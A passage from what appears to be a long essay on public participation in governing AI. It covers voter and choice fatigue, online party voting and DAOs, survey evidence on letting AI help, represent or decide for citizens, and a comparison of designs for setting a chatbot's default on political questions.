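| 6 months to 2 years before | −0.7 points |
| 2 to 4 years before | −0.6 points |
| 4 to 5 years before | No clear effect |

Kostelka and colleagues also combined the earlier votes into an index that gives recent ones more weight. A nationwide vote held t years earlier adds about e^(−t), so one held a week earlier adds almost 1 and one held a year earlier adds 0.37. Each additional point lowered turnout by 2.88 percentage points.

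Countries may hold extra elections because their politics is in trouble, and that trouble could itself keep voters at home. To deal with this, Kostelka and colleagues looked at England in 2017, when some areas had local elections five weeks before a general election. Turnout was normally about 3 percentage points higher in the 317 constituencies with local elections that year than in the other 216, but in the 2017 general election the gap shrank to 1.8 points. They estimate that the local elections lowered general election turnout by between 0.4 and 1.6 points, depending on the method.

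The German state of Hesse provides another test, because its towns and districts elect mayors and district heads at different times. Garmann (2017), in *Election frequency, choice fatigue, and voter turnout*, found that turnout fell when another election had taken place shortly before, and fell more in elections that voters considered less important. He found no effect on federal elections, the most important ones. Kostelka and colleagues reanalysed his data, giving more weight to recent votes, and estimated that a vote 100 days earlier lowered federal turnout by about 1.1 percentage points and one a year earlier by about 0.5. The federal result therefore depends on how researchers measure election frequency, but the effect on less important elections does not. People would surely rank a consultation on chatbot rules with the less important elections.

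These effects are real but small, and they apply to each vote rather than to participation as a whole. If 75 percent of citizens vote in one election and 72 percent vote in another soon afterwards, the average citizen has still voted almost twice as often as they would have with only the first election. Supporters of participatory democracy, who think that taking part teaches people to take part, could reasonably care more about the total. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) notes that Swiss researchers consider cumulative engagement more meaningful than turnout in any one referendum. However, Kostelka and colleagues found no sign that extra votes made people keener to vote in the next one.

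Combining votes can raise turnout. Leininger, Rudolph and Zittlau (2016) estimate that holding a mayoral election on the same day as a European Parliament election in Germany raised turnout in the European election by about ten percentage points. Voters could make both choices in one trip to the polling station. Some presumably came to vote for mayor, so a developer that merged two consultations few people cared about couldn't expect the same gain.

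### Why people tire of voting

One explanation, given in LSE's *Holding frequent national elections may lead to lower turnout* (2021), is the work of collecting and processing information before each vote.

Another explanation is that people feel they have done their duty. Kostelka (2025), in *Understanding Voter Fatigue*, told 12,221 people in five European countries about Peter, a regular voter who was busy at work and skipped a legislative election. Some respondents read that it was the only election that year, while others read that Peter had already voted in one or three others. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated the acceptability of his decision at 4.5 on average when it was the only election and 4.9 when he had already voted in three others. The difference was about as large among people who were interested in politics or considered voting a duty.

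This is a small change in how people judged somebody else, and they may be more forgiving of themselves. If the explanation is right, a sense of duty keeps many tired voters voting. Users might stop answering an AI company's questionnaires much sooner, because few would feel a duty to answer them.

### Requests that lead to nothing

The Kampala experiment by Buntaine and colleagues is still the best evidence on whether a lack of response discourages people from taking part. In randomly chosen neighbourhoods, the city government used residents' reports and told them so. People who heard nothing back were less likely to report. Neither the number of reports the city wanted nor the effort of sending one can explain that difference.

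In most real cases the causes are hard to separate. Italy's Five Star Movement, a party launched in 2009, promised its members direct democracy over the internet. Deseriis, in *Digital Movement Parties*, counts 65 online ballots between December 2012 and December 2017, or about one a month. In September 2017 the party asked its members to choose a candidate for prime minister. *From online participation to offline consensus* (Vittori and de Candia, 2018) reports that about 150,000 members were eligible and 37,442 voted, a turnout of 25 percent.

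Vittori and de Candia show that participation had been falling for years while the party did well in elections. The average number of voters fell along with the percentage of members who voted, so an influx of less committed members can't fully explain the decline.

Monthly ballots may have tired people, but members also had good reason to doubt their influence. The leaders chose the topics and timing of the ballots. On Rousseau, the Five Star Movement's online platform, members could comment on draft laws but couldn't discuss them with one another, and most drafts reached parliament with little or no change. Deseriis adds that the party may have come to care more about winning elections than about involving its members. Giacomini reports in *The Rise and Fall of ‘Digital Utopianism’ in the Five Star Movement* that the party replaced Rousseau in 2021 and reorganised itself more like a traditional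 party.

### People who have already served

Members of a citizens' assembly do a lot of work over several weekends, but they usually serve only once. The main risk is that they drop out between weekends, which is why Luxembourg's climate assembly had substitutes. A low drop-out rate shows that members could tolerate the workload, but it leaves out people who declined the invitation because they expected to hate it.

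People who have taken part often say they would do it again, as nearly all of Neblo and colleagues' participants did. But those participants' sessions with members of Congress lasted only an hour, and saying yes did not commit them to anything. Offering former assembly members a second seat and counting how many accept would give better evidence, but assemblies normally draw new members each time. Disappointment like that of the French climate assembly's members could put people off a second assembly even if they enjoyed the first.

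### What happens when the voting never stops

Germany's Pirate Party, founded in 2006 to campaign for internet freedom, came close to continuous voting. It used LiquidFeedback, a website where any member could propose a policy, vote on other people's proposals, or delegate their vote to another member, who could pass it on to somebody else. Members could take back a delegated vote at any time.

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the site's records from August 2010 to November 2013. Members raised 3,565 issues in that time, about three a day, but the typical voter voted only eight times.

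| Activity | Members | Share of the 13,836 users |
|---|---|---|
| Voted more than 10 times | 3,658 | 26% |
| Voted more than 100 times | 1,156 | 8% |
| Voted more than 1,000 times | 54 | 0.4% |

These figures mean that the most active 8 percent cast at least a third of the 499,009 votes, and probably far more. Delegation added to their influence, because people who received delegations were usually among the most active members. Only 38 voters held more than 100 delegations.

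Members didn't always agree with the delegates they chose. Before a member delegated a vote, the two had agreed on 61 percent of the proposals they both voted on, compared with 51 percent for two members picked at random. Kling and colleagues found that the most powerful delegates often voted with the majority and didn't use their full power to change results. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) argues in response that a more even distribution of power could still be desirable. Members have no guarantee that powerful delegates will continue to show restraint.

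The number of votes and a dispute over power may both have tired members of Germany's Pirate Party. Kling and colleagues report that many users became inactive during a debate over whether powerful delegates made the party's online voting system, LiquidFeedback, undemocratic. In May 2013, the party's Bavarian branch blocked a plan to turn LiquidFeedback into a permanent online assembly. Martin Haase, a leading delegate who had beaten the party's board several times without holding any office, told Deseriis in an interview that "an informal power can be very powerful".

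Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, manage software on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single company controls. People who hold a DAO's tokens, which they can usually buy and sell, vote on changes to the software and on how to spend the organisation's money. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites research that puts average participation at about 6.3 percent.

On an average proposal at Compound, a DAO that runs a lending service, voters used a third of the voting power that token holders had assigned to them. Even so, *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) finds that about three voters were usually enough to pass a proposal.

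Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied 48 large DAOs in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026). In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. Fatigue can't be the main reason for this concentration, because votes depend on tokens and some people own far more of them than others. Many holders also keep their tokens on exchanges, which often can't vote with them or are discouraged from doing so. Delegation raised participation but often concentrated power further. In a fifth of the DAOs, the ten biggest delegates' combined share of the voting power was over 5 percentage points larger than that of the ten biggest direct voters.

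Frequent votes don't always drive people away. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found only small changes in participation over time in a group of DAOs, one of which had about 21 proposals a month. It suggests that active members could lose interest where proposals are rare. But standing delegations could keep participation steady even when the people who delegated their votes pay no attention.

### Walzer's free evenings

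The political philosopher Michael Walzer anticipated this concentration of influence in his 1968 essay "A Day in the Life of the Socialist Citizen". *Socialist Citizen* (2020) reproduces his paraphrase of Karl Marx's picture of a free person, who in a single day can hunt, fish, tend cattle and, after dinner, be a critic, without making any of them his profession. Walzer points out that if citizens also governed everything together, this person would have to attend a meeting about stocking the forests before he could hunt, and further meetings about fish and cattle would use up the rest of his free day.

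Most people would skip many of the meetings, for good reasons such as children, friends or tiredness. Decisions would then fall to whoever kept turning up. Walzer worries that a system meant to give everybody power would instead give it to unelected people with free evenings. This could happen even if nobody got worn out, because some people have more spare time to begin with. A nurse who often works in the evening would lose influence to a retired engineer who enjoys debating chatbots.

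Walzer still wants citizens to take part, but alongside elected representatives, so that people who stay at home have a vote and the activists have to answer to them. He also values Marx's critic, who can miss the meeting and still complain about its decision after dinner, and he thinks the people who attended should have to listen. Walzer would protect the nurse's say and her right to object even when she isn't taking part.

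### What should carry over to AI

Choice fatigue will probably carry over to AI, because it depends more on the length of the list than on the subject. It may be worse for AI, since voters who know little about a rule can't fall back on party labels. Influence should also concentrate among a few people in any open process that asks for constant decisions. Pirate Party members joined because they believed in online democracy, yet most rarely voted, and ordinary chatbot users have less reason to keep taking part. Better software may reduce the effort, but *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* notes that digital voting hasn't been shown to raise turnout.

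The size of the election effect is a poor guide to the effect of repeated consultations. If a developer consulted the same users every three months, the index that Kostelka and colleagues use would settle at about 3.5, above the highest value in their European data (3.26). If three developers did this in different months, it would reach about 11.5. Nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing at the same rate beyond the European range, levels off or suddenly gets worse. A consultation can also take five minutes at home, while an election involves weeks of campaigning and often a trip to a polling station.

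The figures from DAOs apply least to steering AI systems, because voting power in a DAO depends on wealth. They would be relevant if a developer gave more votes to customers who paid more.

No AI developer seems to have run a public process for long enough to show whether participants tire of being asked. A developer with millions of users could find out within a year by randomly assigning some users to be invited every month and others only twice. It could also vary the number of questions and tell half of each group what it had changed because of their answers. At the end of the year, it would send everyone the same short invitation and compare how many in each group replied.

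## Whether people would let AI help, speak or decide for them

If taking part wears people out, AI could do some of the work for them. Suppose a developer asks the nurse whether to change its chatbot's default for political questions. An AI assistant could explain the proposal during her break and leave the answer to her. An AI representative that knew her views could answer for her, or debate other people's representatives while she works. An AI system could also make the decision itself, without asking anyone.

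Researchers have already built AI systems that help people deliberate and systems that speak for them. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a German assembly whose members could question a chatbot about the experts' material whenever they liked. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for people. Each agent starts from one person's views and takes part when that person can't.

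All three uses lower C, the time and effort in the formula that Sjoberg and colleagues applied to pothole reports. They don't raise P, the chance of having an effect, and may reduce it. If AI makes it easy for a million people to comment on a draft, each comment counts for less. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) also repeats a warning that AI can flood members of parliament with fabricated messages from constituents. An official who can't tell which messages are real has a reason to discount them all.

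### What people said they wanted

The Collective Intelligence Project is the nonprofit that worked with Anthropic on a constitution based on public input. In 2026 it asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI in community decisions, as part of round 9 of its Global Dialogues, a series of online consultations. The first three rows of the table come from one question about how people would most like such decisions handled.

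| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| An AI helps me understand the issues while I decide | 49.7% |
| A human decides for me | 8.4% |
| An AI decides for me | 3.7% |
| Comfortable with an AI writing my arguments | 30.6% |
| Comfortable with an AI representing my arguments | 26.6% |
| Comfortable with an AI attending a meeting in my place | 9.5% |
| AI could make better decisions for me than elected representatives | 36.6% |
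| AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it is more accurate | 65.8% |

The number of people who thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives was about ten times the number who wanted AI to decide for them. One explanation, which participants widely endorsed, was that humans should decide because they are the ones affected. That reason would apply even if AI made better decisions.

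People were more willing to hand over a decision when the question mentioned how much time making it themselves would take. Thirty-three percent preferred having an AI quickly apply existing rules over holding a longer meeting in person, compared with 3.7 percent who chose AI in the other question. Part of the gap is explained by the fact that applying rules is a smaller power than making them. But the other question also didn't mention a meeting, and people may find it easier to insist on deciding for themselves when they haven't been told how long it will take.

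In one survey, 48.7 percent of participants said that one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would not change anything, which is an obstacle AI can't remove. In the same survey, 77.2 percent said they would be more likely to take part if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what a community decision would mean for their household. These answers are compatible, since a person may want to know what is at stake and still expect officials to ignore her. However, participants were not asked whether a report by a council clerk would work as well, so they may be attracted by the information rather than the AI.

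### Why the survey doesn't settle the stealth question

Hibbing and Theiss-Morse hold that most people would happily leave politics to unselfish decision-makers. If so, more than 8.4 percent of participants should have wanted a human to decide for them. The participants' youth can't explain the low figure. Sixty-seven percent were under 35, but even if everyone who chose a human decider was 35 or older, they would be only about a quarter of the participants in that age group.

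The way the survey recruited its participants is a bigger problem. The Collective Intelligence Project found them through Prolific, a website where people sign up to answer researchers' questions for money, and it acknowledges that they were more urban and more digitally engaged than most people. Carol, who stayed home to watch *Wheel of Fortune* instead of going to the council meeting, seems less likely than most to sign up to discuss democracy. The survey covered 69 countries with an average of 16 people in each, and the organisation says it is not a representative poll.

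The question also didn't say whether the human decider was unselfish, the condition that matters most to Hibbing and Theiss-Morse. A participant who pictured her local politicians would have said no whether or not the stealth view is true of her. A fairer test would describe a competent person with nothing to gain from the decision, and tell participants how many evenings it would take to decide for themselves.

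The Collective Intelligence Project has an interest in the result, because it exists to bring public input into AI development. In its write-up, it calls letting AI decide "democratic surrender" and using AI as an assistant "democratic empowerment", so its preference is fairly clear. To its credit, it also published figures that fit this contrast less well, such as the finding that a quarter of participants would let AI represent their arguments.

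Participants were thinking about community decisions, such as local services and spending, rather than a model specification. The topic closest to a model specification was rules for online content, where 40.9 percent wanted AI assistance and 22.2 percent wanted human assistance. People know more about local issues than about how a developer trains a chatbot, so they might want more help with AI rules, or be more willing to leave those rules to somebody else.

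### Whether AI puts people off taking part

The assistant in the Global Dialogues works for one person, who can ignore it, but people in a group can't ignore an AI system that runs their discussion. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) tested how people react to that prospect, using a survey experiment with 1,850 adults chosen to match the German population.

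Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running an online discussion, such as choosing participants, summarising contributions or flagging disruptive behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to human moderators. After each description, they asked how interested the respondent would be in taking part.

| | Human moderators | AI |
|---|---|---|
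| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Expected a good-quality discussion | 56.9% | 47.5% |

Willingness falls by about 16 percent in relative terms. If take-up of real invitations fell by the same proportion, a rate of 3 percent would drop to about 2.5 percent, and an organiser could recruit the same number of people by sending more letters.

More letters wouldn't change who stays away, though. The drop was 0.30 points on a seven-point scale for a person with average worries about AI. A rough calculation from the researchers' estimates puts it at about 0.47 points for someone clearly more worried than average and 0.13 for someone clearly less worried. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide" because it doesn't follow differences in education or income, as such divides usually do. Losing some of the people who fear AI may not matter much in a discussion of road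 repairs, but it removes people from one side of the argument when the topic is how AI should behave.

Suppose half the public is worried about AI and half is relaxed about it. If 3 percent of the relaxed half and 2 percent of the worried half accept an invitation, 60 percent of the volunteers will be relaxed. An organiser who balanced the group by age, gender and education could miss this imbalance. Asking volunteers about their attitudes to AI before the final draw would reveal it.

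People particularly disliked the use of AI to summarise contributions and combine opinions, the tasks researchers consider most promising for it. They minded its use for checking facts less. Among 761 respondents who had at least once shown no interest in taking part, 45 percent gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13 percent said they preferred dealing with humans.

These respondents were reacting to a sentence or two, not to a discussion they had experienced. Because each saw both versions, they may also have noticed the comparison and exaggerated the difference. People who have tried AI moderation are more positive. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a study of Stanford's online platform in which participants rated discussions with an AI moderator about as highly as those with a human one. In another experiment, an AI system drafted statements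 that a group could agree on, and participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome.

AI may also encourage people already on a platform to take part. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a test in which a tool that recommended other people's comments increased participation without making users feel less independent.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that many studies of this kind require or pay people to take part, so they miss anybody who would have refused on hearing that AI was involved. The two sets of results are compatible, because AI could improve a discussion for the people in it and still keep others away. Organisers would have to tell people about the AI when inviting them, then count how many came, to find out which effect is larger.

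### Letting an AI speak for a person

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) distinguishes a single AI politician that listens to everyone from many agents that each answer to one person. The second idea sounds more democratic, because each person could tell their own agent what they think and correct it when it misunderstood them.

In *AI Suffrage*, Suter, Meckel and colleagues asked 6,043 people about a more drastic version, an imaginary system in which AI would vote instead of citizens. The government would gather digital data about citizens, work out their political preferences and pass the proposals that most of them would support.

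| Country | Would support the system | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 39% | 34% |
| Switzerland | 37% | 37% |
| United States | 37% | 45% |
| Greece | 25% | 50% |

This is far more support than the 9.5 percent who would send an AI to a meeting. One reason is that Suter and colleagues asked whether people would support a single proposal, without mentioning alternatives. They also recruited people through links in apps and offered small rewards, so their sample probably liked technology more than most people do. Still, the figures are too high to dismiss. In three of the four countries, people who felt unsure of their political judgement were more willing to accept the system. Such people tend to decline invitations to assemblies because they don't feel competent, so an AI representative might appeal most to the people who are hardest to recruit.

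An agent doesn't have to be right about everybody to get a majority right, but its mistakes must not all lean the same way. Suppose 55 percent of users support a rule and agents misreport one person in ten. If they are equally likely to misreport supporters and opponents, the agents will report:

0.55 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 54 percent support

If the agents misreport 10 percent of supporters and no opponents, recorded support falls to 0.55 × 0.9, or 49.5 percent, and the rule loses. Agents that all run on the same model could easily share this kind of mistake.

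Discussion is also hard to delegate, because people sometimes change their minds during it. If the nurse's agent never changes its position, it is only filling in a survey for her, but if another agent's argument persuades it, it will express a view on her behalf without her having heard the reason for it. She could ask for a short summary of the argument and approve the change herself, but she would then be taking part again, and the agent would save her less effort.

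### Letting an AI decide

AI decision-makers might appeal to people who dislike politicians, since an AI system has no salary and does not seek re-election. In IE University's surveys, about half of Europeans favoured giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, but König (2022) notes in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* that the question combined this with cutting the number of politicians. Some people may have agreed because they wanted a smaller parliament.

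König asked 1,115 Germans about six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to making decisions in place of politicians. Only routine paperwork scored above the midpoint of the scale. About 10 percent of respondents rated replacing politicians at the midpoint or higher.

He then compared these answers with the kind of democracy that people wanted. Those who wanted experts to run politics were generally no more likely than others to want AI to replace politicians, although two alternative measures showed a weak link. Suter and colleagues also found no effect of support for expert rule in any of their four countries. König suggests that people who favour experts are thinking of human ones. A human expert can explain herself to a parliamentary committee, but Bertsou and colleagues argue, in a chapter summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that AI can make public decisions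 harder to question.

People were more open to AI replacing politicians if they held what König calls a post-democratic view, in which professional politicians govern without bothering citizens. This is close to stealth democracy, although König deliberately left distrust of politicians out of his measure. Dissatisfaction with politics had little to do with support for AI, so people seem willing to let a machine decide more because they want to be left alone than because they are angry. The link between the post-democratic view and support for AI is modest, and it explains differences within a public that mostly rejects replacing politicians with AI.

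Pickering and colleagues found similar resistance in November 2024. Nearly four in five British respondents completely rejected "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". The mention of robots probably put some people off, but almost half also completely rejected AI that helped members of parliament to make better decisions. Japanese respondents were less hostile to both. British opposition to AI assistance contrasts with its popularity in the Global Dialogues. The samples are very different, but people may also prefer an AI that works for them to one that works for politicians.

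People accept AI more readily when it shares power with politicians. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of respondents approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest. But in real elections in Tama City, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, a candidate who campaigned as an "AI mayor" received thousands of votes in 2018 and only 516 in 2022.

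### Using AI to ask how AI should behave

A developer that used its own chatbot to ask the public about the chatbot's rules would be relying on that chatbot to report people's opinions of it. The survey could still be fair if the chatbot didn't influence the answers and the developer accounted for people who dislike chatbots being less likely to take part.

Collecting people's views through AI is more likely to change the answers than collecting them by telephone. The AI can make one option sound more reasonable when it explains the issue before people answer, and it can turn an angry objection into a mild concern when it summarises the replies. *Agora* (2026) mentions the worry that using language models in this way gives too much "interpretive power" to whoever controls them.

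The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes an "AI-enabled deliberative interface" for collecting people's views. Agnew, the organisation's research director, explains that it uses those views as "ground truth" for evaluating AI models. If the interface distorted what people said, the distortion would become part of the standard for judging AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also used an OpenAI model to sort respondents' reasons for not wanting to take part, many of which were about distrust of AI.

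Such errors don't automatically grow from one round to the next, because each round starts with new answers from people. They could grow if people formed their opinions by talking to the same models, since the organiser would then collect the models' slant as part of people's sincere opinions.

Pickering and colleagues recommend that AI systems in parliaments have audit trails and an appeals process, and both would also help in a consultation. Organisers could publish the original replies beside the AI summary, with names removed, so that critics could write their own summaries. They could also have people check a random sample of AI summaries against the original replies. If people checked 300 and found no serious mistakes, organisers could be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the summaries contained one.

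Participants can check how an AI changes their own words. *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues* (Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside, 2026) reports that most participants approved an AI assistant's changes to their ideas, while a third remained sceptical. But a participant who approves her own edited comment still can't tell whether the AI combined a thousand comments fairly. Running the same comments through models from different developers would reveal some mistakes, but not mistakes that all the models make.

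None of these checks covers people who refused to talk to an AI. To learn what they think, an organiser could invite one random group to a session run by people and another to a session run by AI, then ask everyone who accepted for their views before the discussion began. If the two groups already disagreed about how a chatbot should behave, the type of session had affected who accepted.

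## What the findings mean for setting AI values and rules

Most people turn down most invitations to take part in collective decisions, but this behavior can't by itself establish how much control they ought to have over AI. A developer that concluded the public doesn't want control would still need another reason to leave the rules to its own staff.

### Whether low willingness counts against public control

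One argument for leaving people alone is that it is paternalistic to press them to take part when they don't want to. Reformers may do this because they believe that taking part makes people better citizens. But a nurse who would rather spend her Saturday at home, for example, could reasonably resent the pressure, since how she spends her day off is her own business.

Inviting a nurse to help set an AI system's rules imposes very little on her, because she can ignore the invitation. The objection that participation is a burden is much stronger against schemes that give power to whoever turns up. She must then either attend or live under rules written by people with more free time, when she might have preferred to leave the rules to a competent official.

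The usual reply is that people can value a right they seldom use. Few people ever stand trial, but most would object to losing the right to a fair one. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, cite an experiment in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Participants who could discuss and change the division thought it fairer, even though 80 percent of the groups changed nothing. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not have this effect. However, the discussion may have convinced participants that no better division existed. Participants also used their say by discussing the division, so the experiment can't show that people value a say they never use.

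Wielinga and Buijsman also argue, without relying on experiments, that developers can treat the people affected by AI as equals only if they listen to them, whether or not listening improves the rules. If the nurse's manager always gives her the shifts she wants but could stop tomorrow without explanation, she still depends on his goodwill. Drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, Wielinga and Buijsman count domination as an injustice in its own right. An AI company's power over its users is similar to the manager's, though milder because users can switch.

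The political theorist Dennis Thompson argues more generally that facts about present behaviour do not refute a standard for judging it. Many drivers speed, but that doesn't show the speed limit is too low. Likewise, someone who believes people should govern themselves can blame low attendance at a meeting on how the meeting works.

Thompson's point defends the standard but not every plan for meeting it. A plan that needs millions of people to give up their evenings will fail. The evidence also bears directly on the standard itself for anyone who thinks people should have the kind of government they want. Low willingness to take part is therefore a strong reason not to build processes that take a lot of time from a lot of people, but a much weaker reason to deny people a say, since they can have one through representatives, random samples and a right to object.

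### Himmelreich's case against "democratizing AI"

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to broader and deeper participation:

- It rests on weak grounds, because it doesn't answer a real need for legitimacy.
- It overlaps with existing ways of governing.
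- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustice.
- It is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which might suit the nurse if she mainly wants sensible rules and somewhere to complain.

*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains Himmelreich's argument that participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions. Coercive power or pervasive effects on people's lives could justify it, but he thinks AI adds neither. On his view, software that helps a judge is coercive only because courts already are, and a chatbot can't force anyone to do anything.

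Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts rely on it. This is a good argument about loan software but a weaker one about chatbots, which people can choose not to use. But they can't avoid the result of a referendum in which thousands of their neighbours asked a chatbot for advice.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the moral case for public decisions is stronger when the effects fall on third parties, people can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost. A chatbot's default for political questions probably meets the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how much chatbots sway voters, which may not be much if requests for voting advice are as rare as Anthropic found.

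The amount of public time needed also depends on how many people take part. Maas and Moreno Inglés agree with Himmelreich that involving everyone is neither feasible nor desirable. They favour representative groups, which take up far less of the public's time.

The best answer to Himmelreich is that his alternative works only where there is a public administration to improve. Police forces answer to elected governments, so the software they use falls under public control. Model specifications are written by company staff, and in the United States the First Amendment may prevent an agency from taking over. Participation wouldn't duplicate public control there, because none exists. His case is therefore strong for AI in public services but weaker for the rules that developers write for their own models.

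Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, treat eight common sceptical arguments about democratising AI as misconceptions, though they accept that it may still have drawbacks.

### Disagreement about how AI should behave

If people broadly agreed about how AI should behave, it would be easier to leave the rules to quiet, competent managers. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found that Americans tend to assume people broadly agree about politics, and people could easily make the same mistake about AI.

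*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from PRISM, a survey of 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries. Respondents wrote two to five sentences about how an AI model should always behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent.

People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted expert consensus, some wanted to hear every side so they could make up their own minds, and some wanted facts even if they were unpopular. If the nurse asks about rent control, an answer that reports what most economists think would please people who trust expert consensus, but people who want every side might call it biased.

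People made opposite requests about other features. The last three columns of the table show how the respondents who mentioned each feature felt about it.

| Feature | Mentioned by | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails, or limits on what the AI will say | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

Respondents mentioned only what came to mind, so those who left out truthfulness may have taken it for granted. The percentages are rough, because two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers agreed only moderately. But neither problem accounts for the split over guardrails, which some respondents saw as protection and others as censorship.

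Surveys find more agreement when they name the goals. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,800 people in Germany and 1,756 in the United States for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025). Accuracy and safety had strong support in both countries. Support was lower for reducing bias and for using AI to promote a vision of a better society, particularly in Germany. A developer could fairly say that the public wants accurate answers, but that doesn't determine which of several accurate answers an AI should give about rent control.

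Agreement also depends on which statements people judge. vTaiwan reports that in the Recursive Public project's global exercise to set priorities, at least 70 percent of participants agreed on 307 of the 389 statements. Only two of the 51 statements a youth group wrote about regional and cultural differences in AI reached that level.

Developers can't resolve the disagreement just by recording which answers users choose. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations from PRISM and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained an error. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that people who ask for truthful answers can't always recognise them.

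Letting each person adjust their own chatbot would remove some of the conflict, especially over tone. Ovadya and colleagues say individuals should ideally make most choices about how they use AI, but not choices that greatly affect other people. Personal settings also leave open what the default should be for the many users who never change it.

People who disagree may still accept a fair judge's decision, so disagreement doesn't prove that the public has to write the rules. But whoever writes them has to side with some people against others, and can't justify that by saying everyone wants the same thing.

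### One rule under five designs

Setting an AI system's default behavior on contested political questions is a useful test case because it requires both knowledge and a choice between values. The table compares five ways to do it.

| Design | Who spends time | Who is missing | Who can object | Which view it satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company decides and publishes its reasons | Company staff | Everyone outside the company | Anyone, but the company judges the complaint | Stealth democracy, if people think the company is unselfish |
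| Expert regulator | Officials and specialists | Most of the public | Companies and citizens, through courts or legislators | Rule by experts |
| Mass survey | Thousands of people, for minutes | People who don't answer surveys | Nobody, unless organisers add an appeal | None fully, though it gives people a say at little cost |
| Citizens' assembly | Perhaps 40 to 150 people, for days | People who decline, and some small minorities | Members during the meetings, and outsiders only if someone reviews the result | Decisions by citizens chosen by lot |
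| Open online process | Whoever joins | Busy, uninterested and offline people | Anyone who joins | People would take part if it made a difference, provided the result has an effect |

Letting the company decide requires the least effort from the public. But the same rule covers both rent control and a ballot measure to tax data centres, which may affect the company's profits. Users who would trust the company on housing have good reason to want someone else to set the default for questions about AI companies.

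A regulator could test thousands of answers for political slant, which few members of the public would want to do. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) sets out the case for experts, which is that AI develops faster than the public can deliberate and that popular agreement can't establish scientific truth. But expertise doesn't settle which values to choose, and a government that controlled the default could use it to protect itself from criticism. For this rule, a regulator seems better suited to measuring slant and publishing the results than to writing the default.

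A ten-minute survey of 3,000 people would take 500 hours of their time in total. It would suit people who want a say but won't give up a Saturday, though only if they are in the sample. Its main weakness is that the pollster has to write the options in advance. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people often distinguish between what AI should do by default and what it should do on request, and a single question about political opinions would miss this.

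An assembly could write a more detailed rule after hearing from economists, campaigners and people who had received slanted answers. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a project in French-speaking Switzerland in which 40 randomly selected citizens produced 20 proposals and 734 residents answered a survey. Using both an assembly and a survey lets organisers check whether the members' starting views match the public's. Lafont's objection that the public would have to defer blindly to the assembly would still apply.

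An open online process lets anyone propose an answer the organisers hadn't considered. But if the rule is about politics, parties and campaign groups have a reason to send their supporters. Even without an organised campaign, people with strong political opinions would probably be the keenest to join.

A combination of designs would work better than any one alone. The developer could survey a random sample of people to find out where they disagree, ask an assembly to draft the rule, and either adopt the draft or publish its reasons for refusing. It could also collect ideas through an open website without treating the number of comments as a vote. Users who took no part could still complain about a slanted answer. The process would take several days for a small group and no time for most people.

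### What self-selection does to the result

Self-selection occurs when people choose whether to join a sample, and those who join have different views from those who don't. Suppose half the public is under 40 and half is older. A developer asks whether its chatbot should give a political opinion whenever a user requests one. Sixty percent of younger people and 30 percent of older people support the idea, so overall support is 45 percent.

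An open online process attracts 800 younger people and 200 older people. Reweighting corrects the age balance to 50/50 by counting each younger participant as 0.625 of a person (0.5 ÷ 0.8) and each older one as 2.5 people (0.5 ÷ 0.2). The table compares the results if participants hold typical views for their age with the results if they are unusually keen on chatbots.

| | Support, under 40 | Support, 40 and over | Overall support |
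|---|---|---|---|
| Whole public | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Typical participants, before reweighting | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| Typical participants, after reweighting | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Keen participants, before reweighting | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Keen participants, after reweighting | 70% | 60% | 65% |

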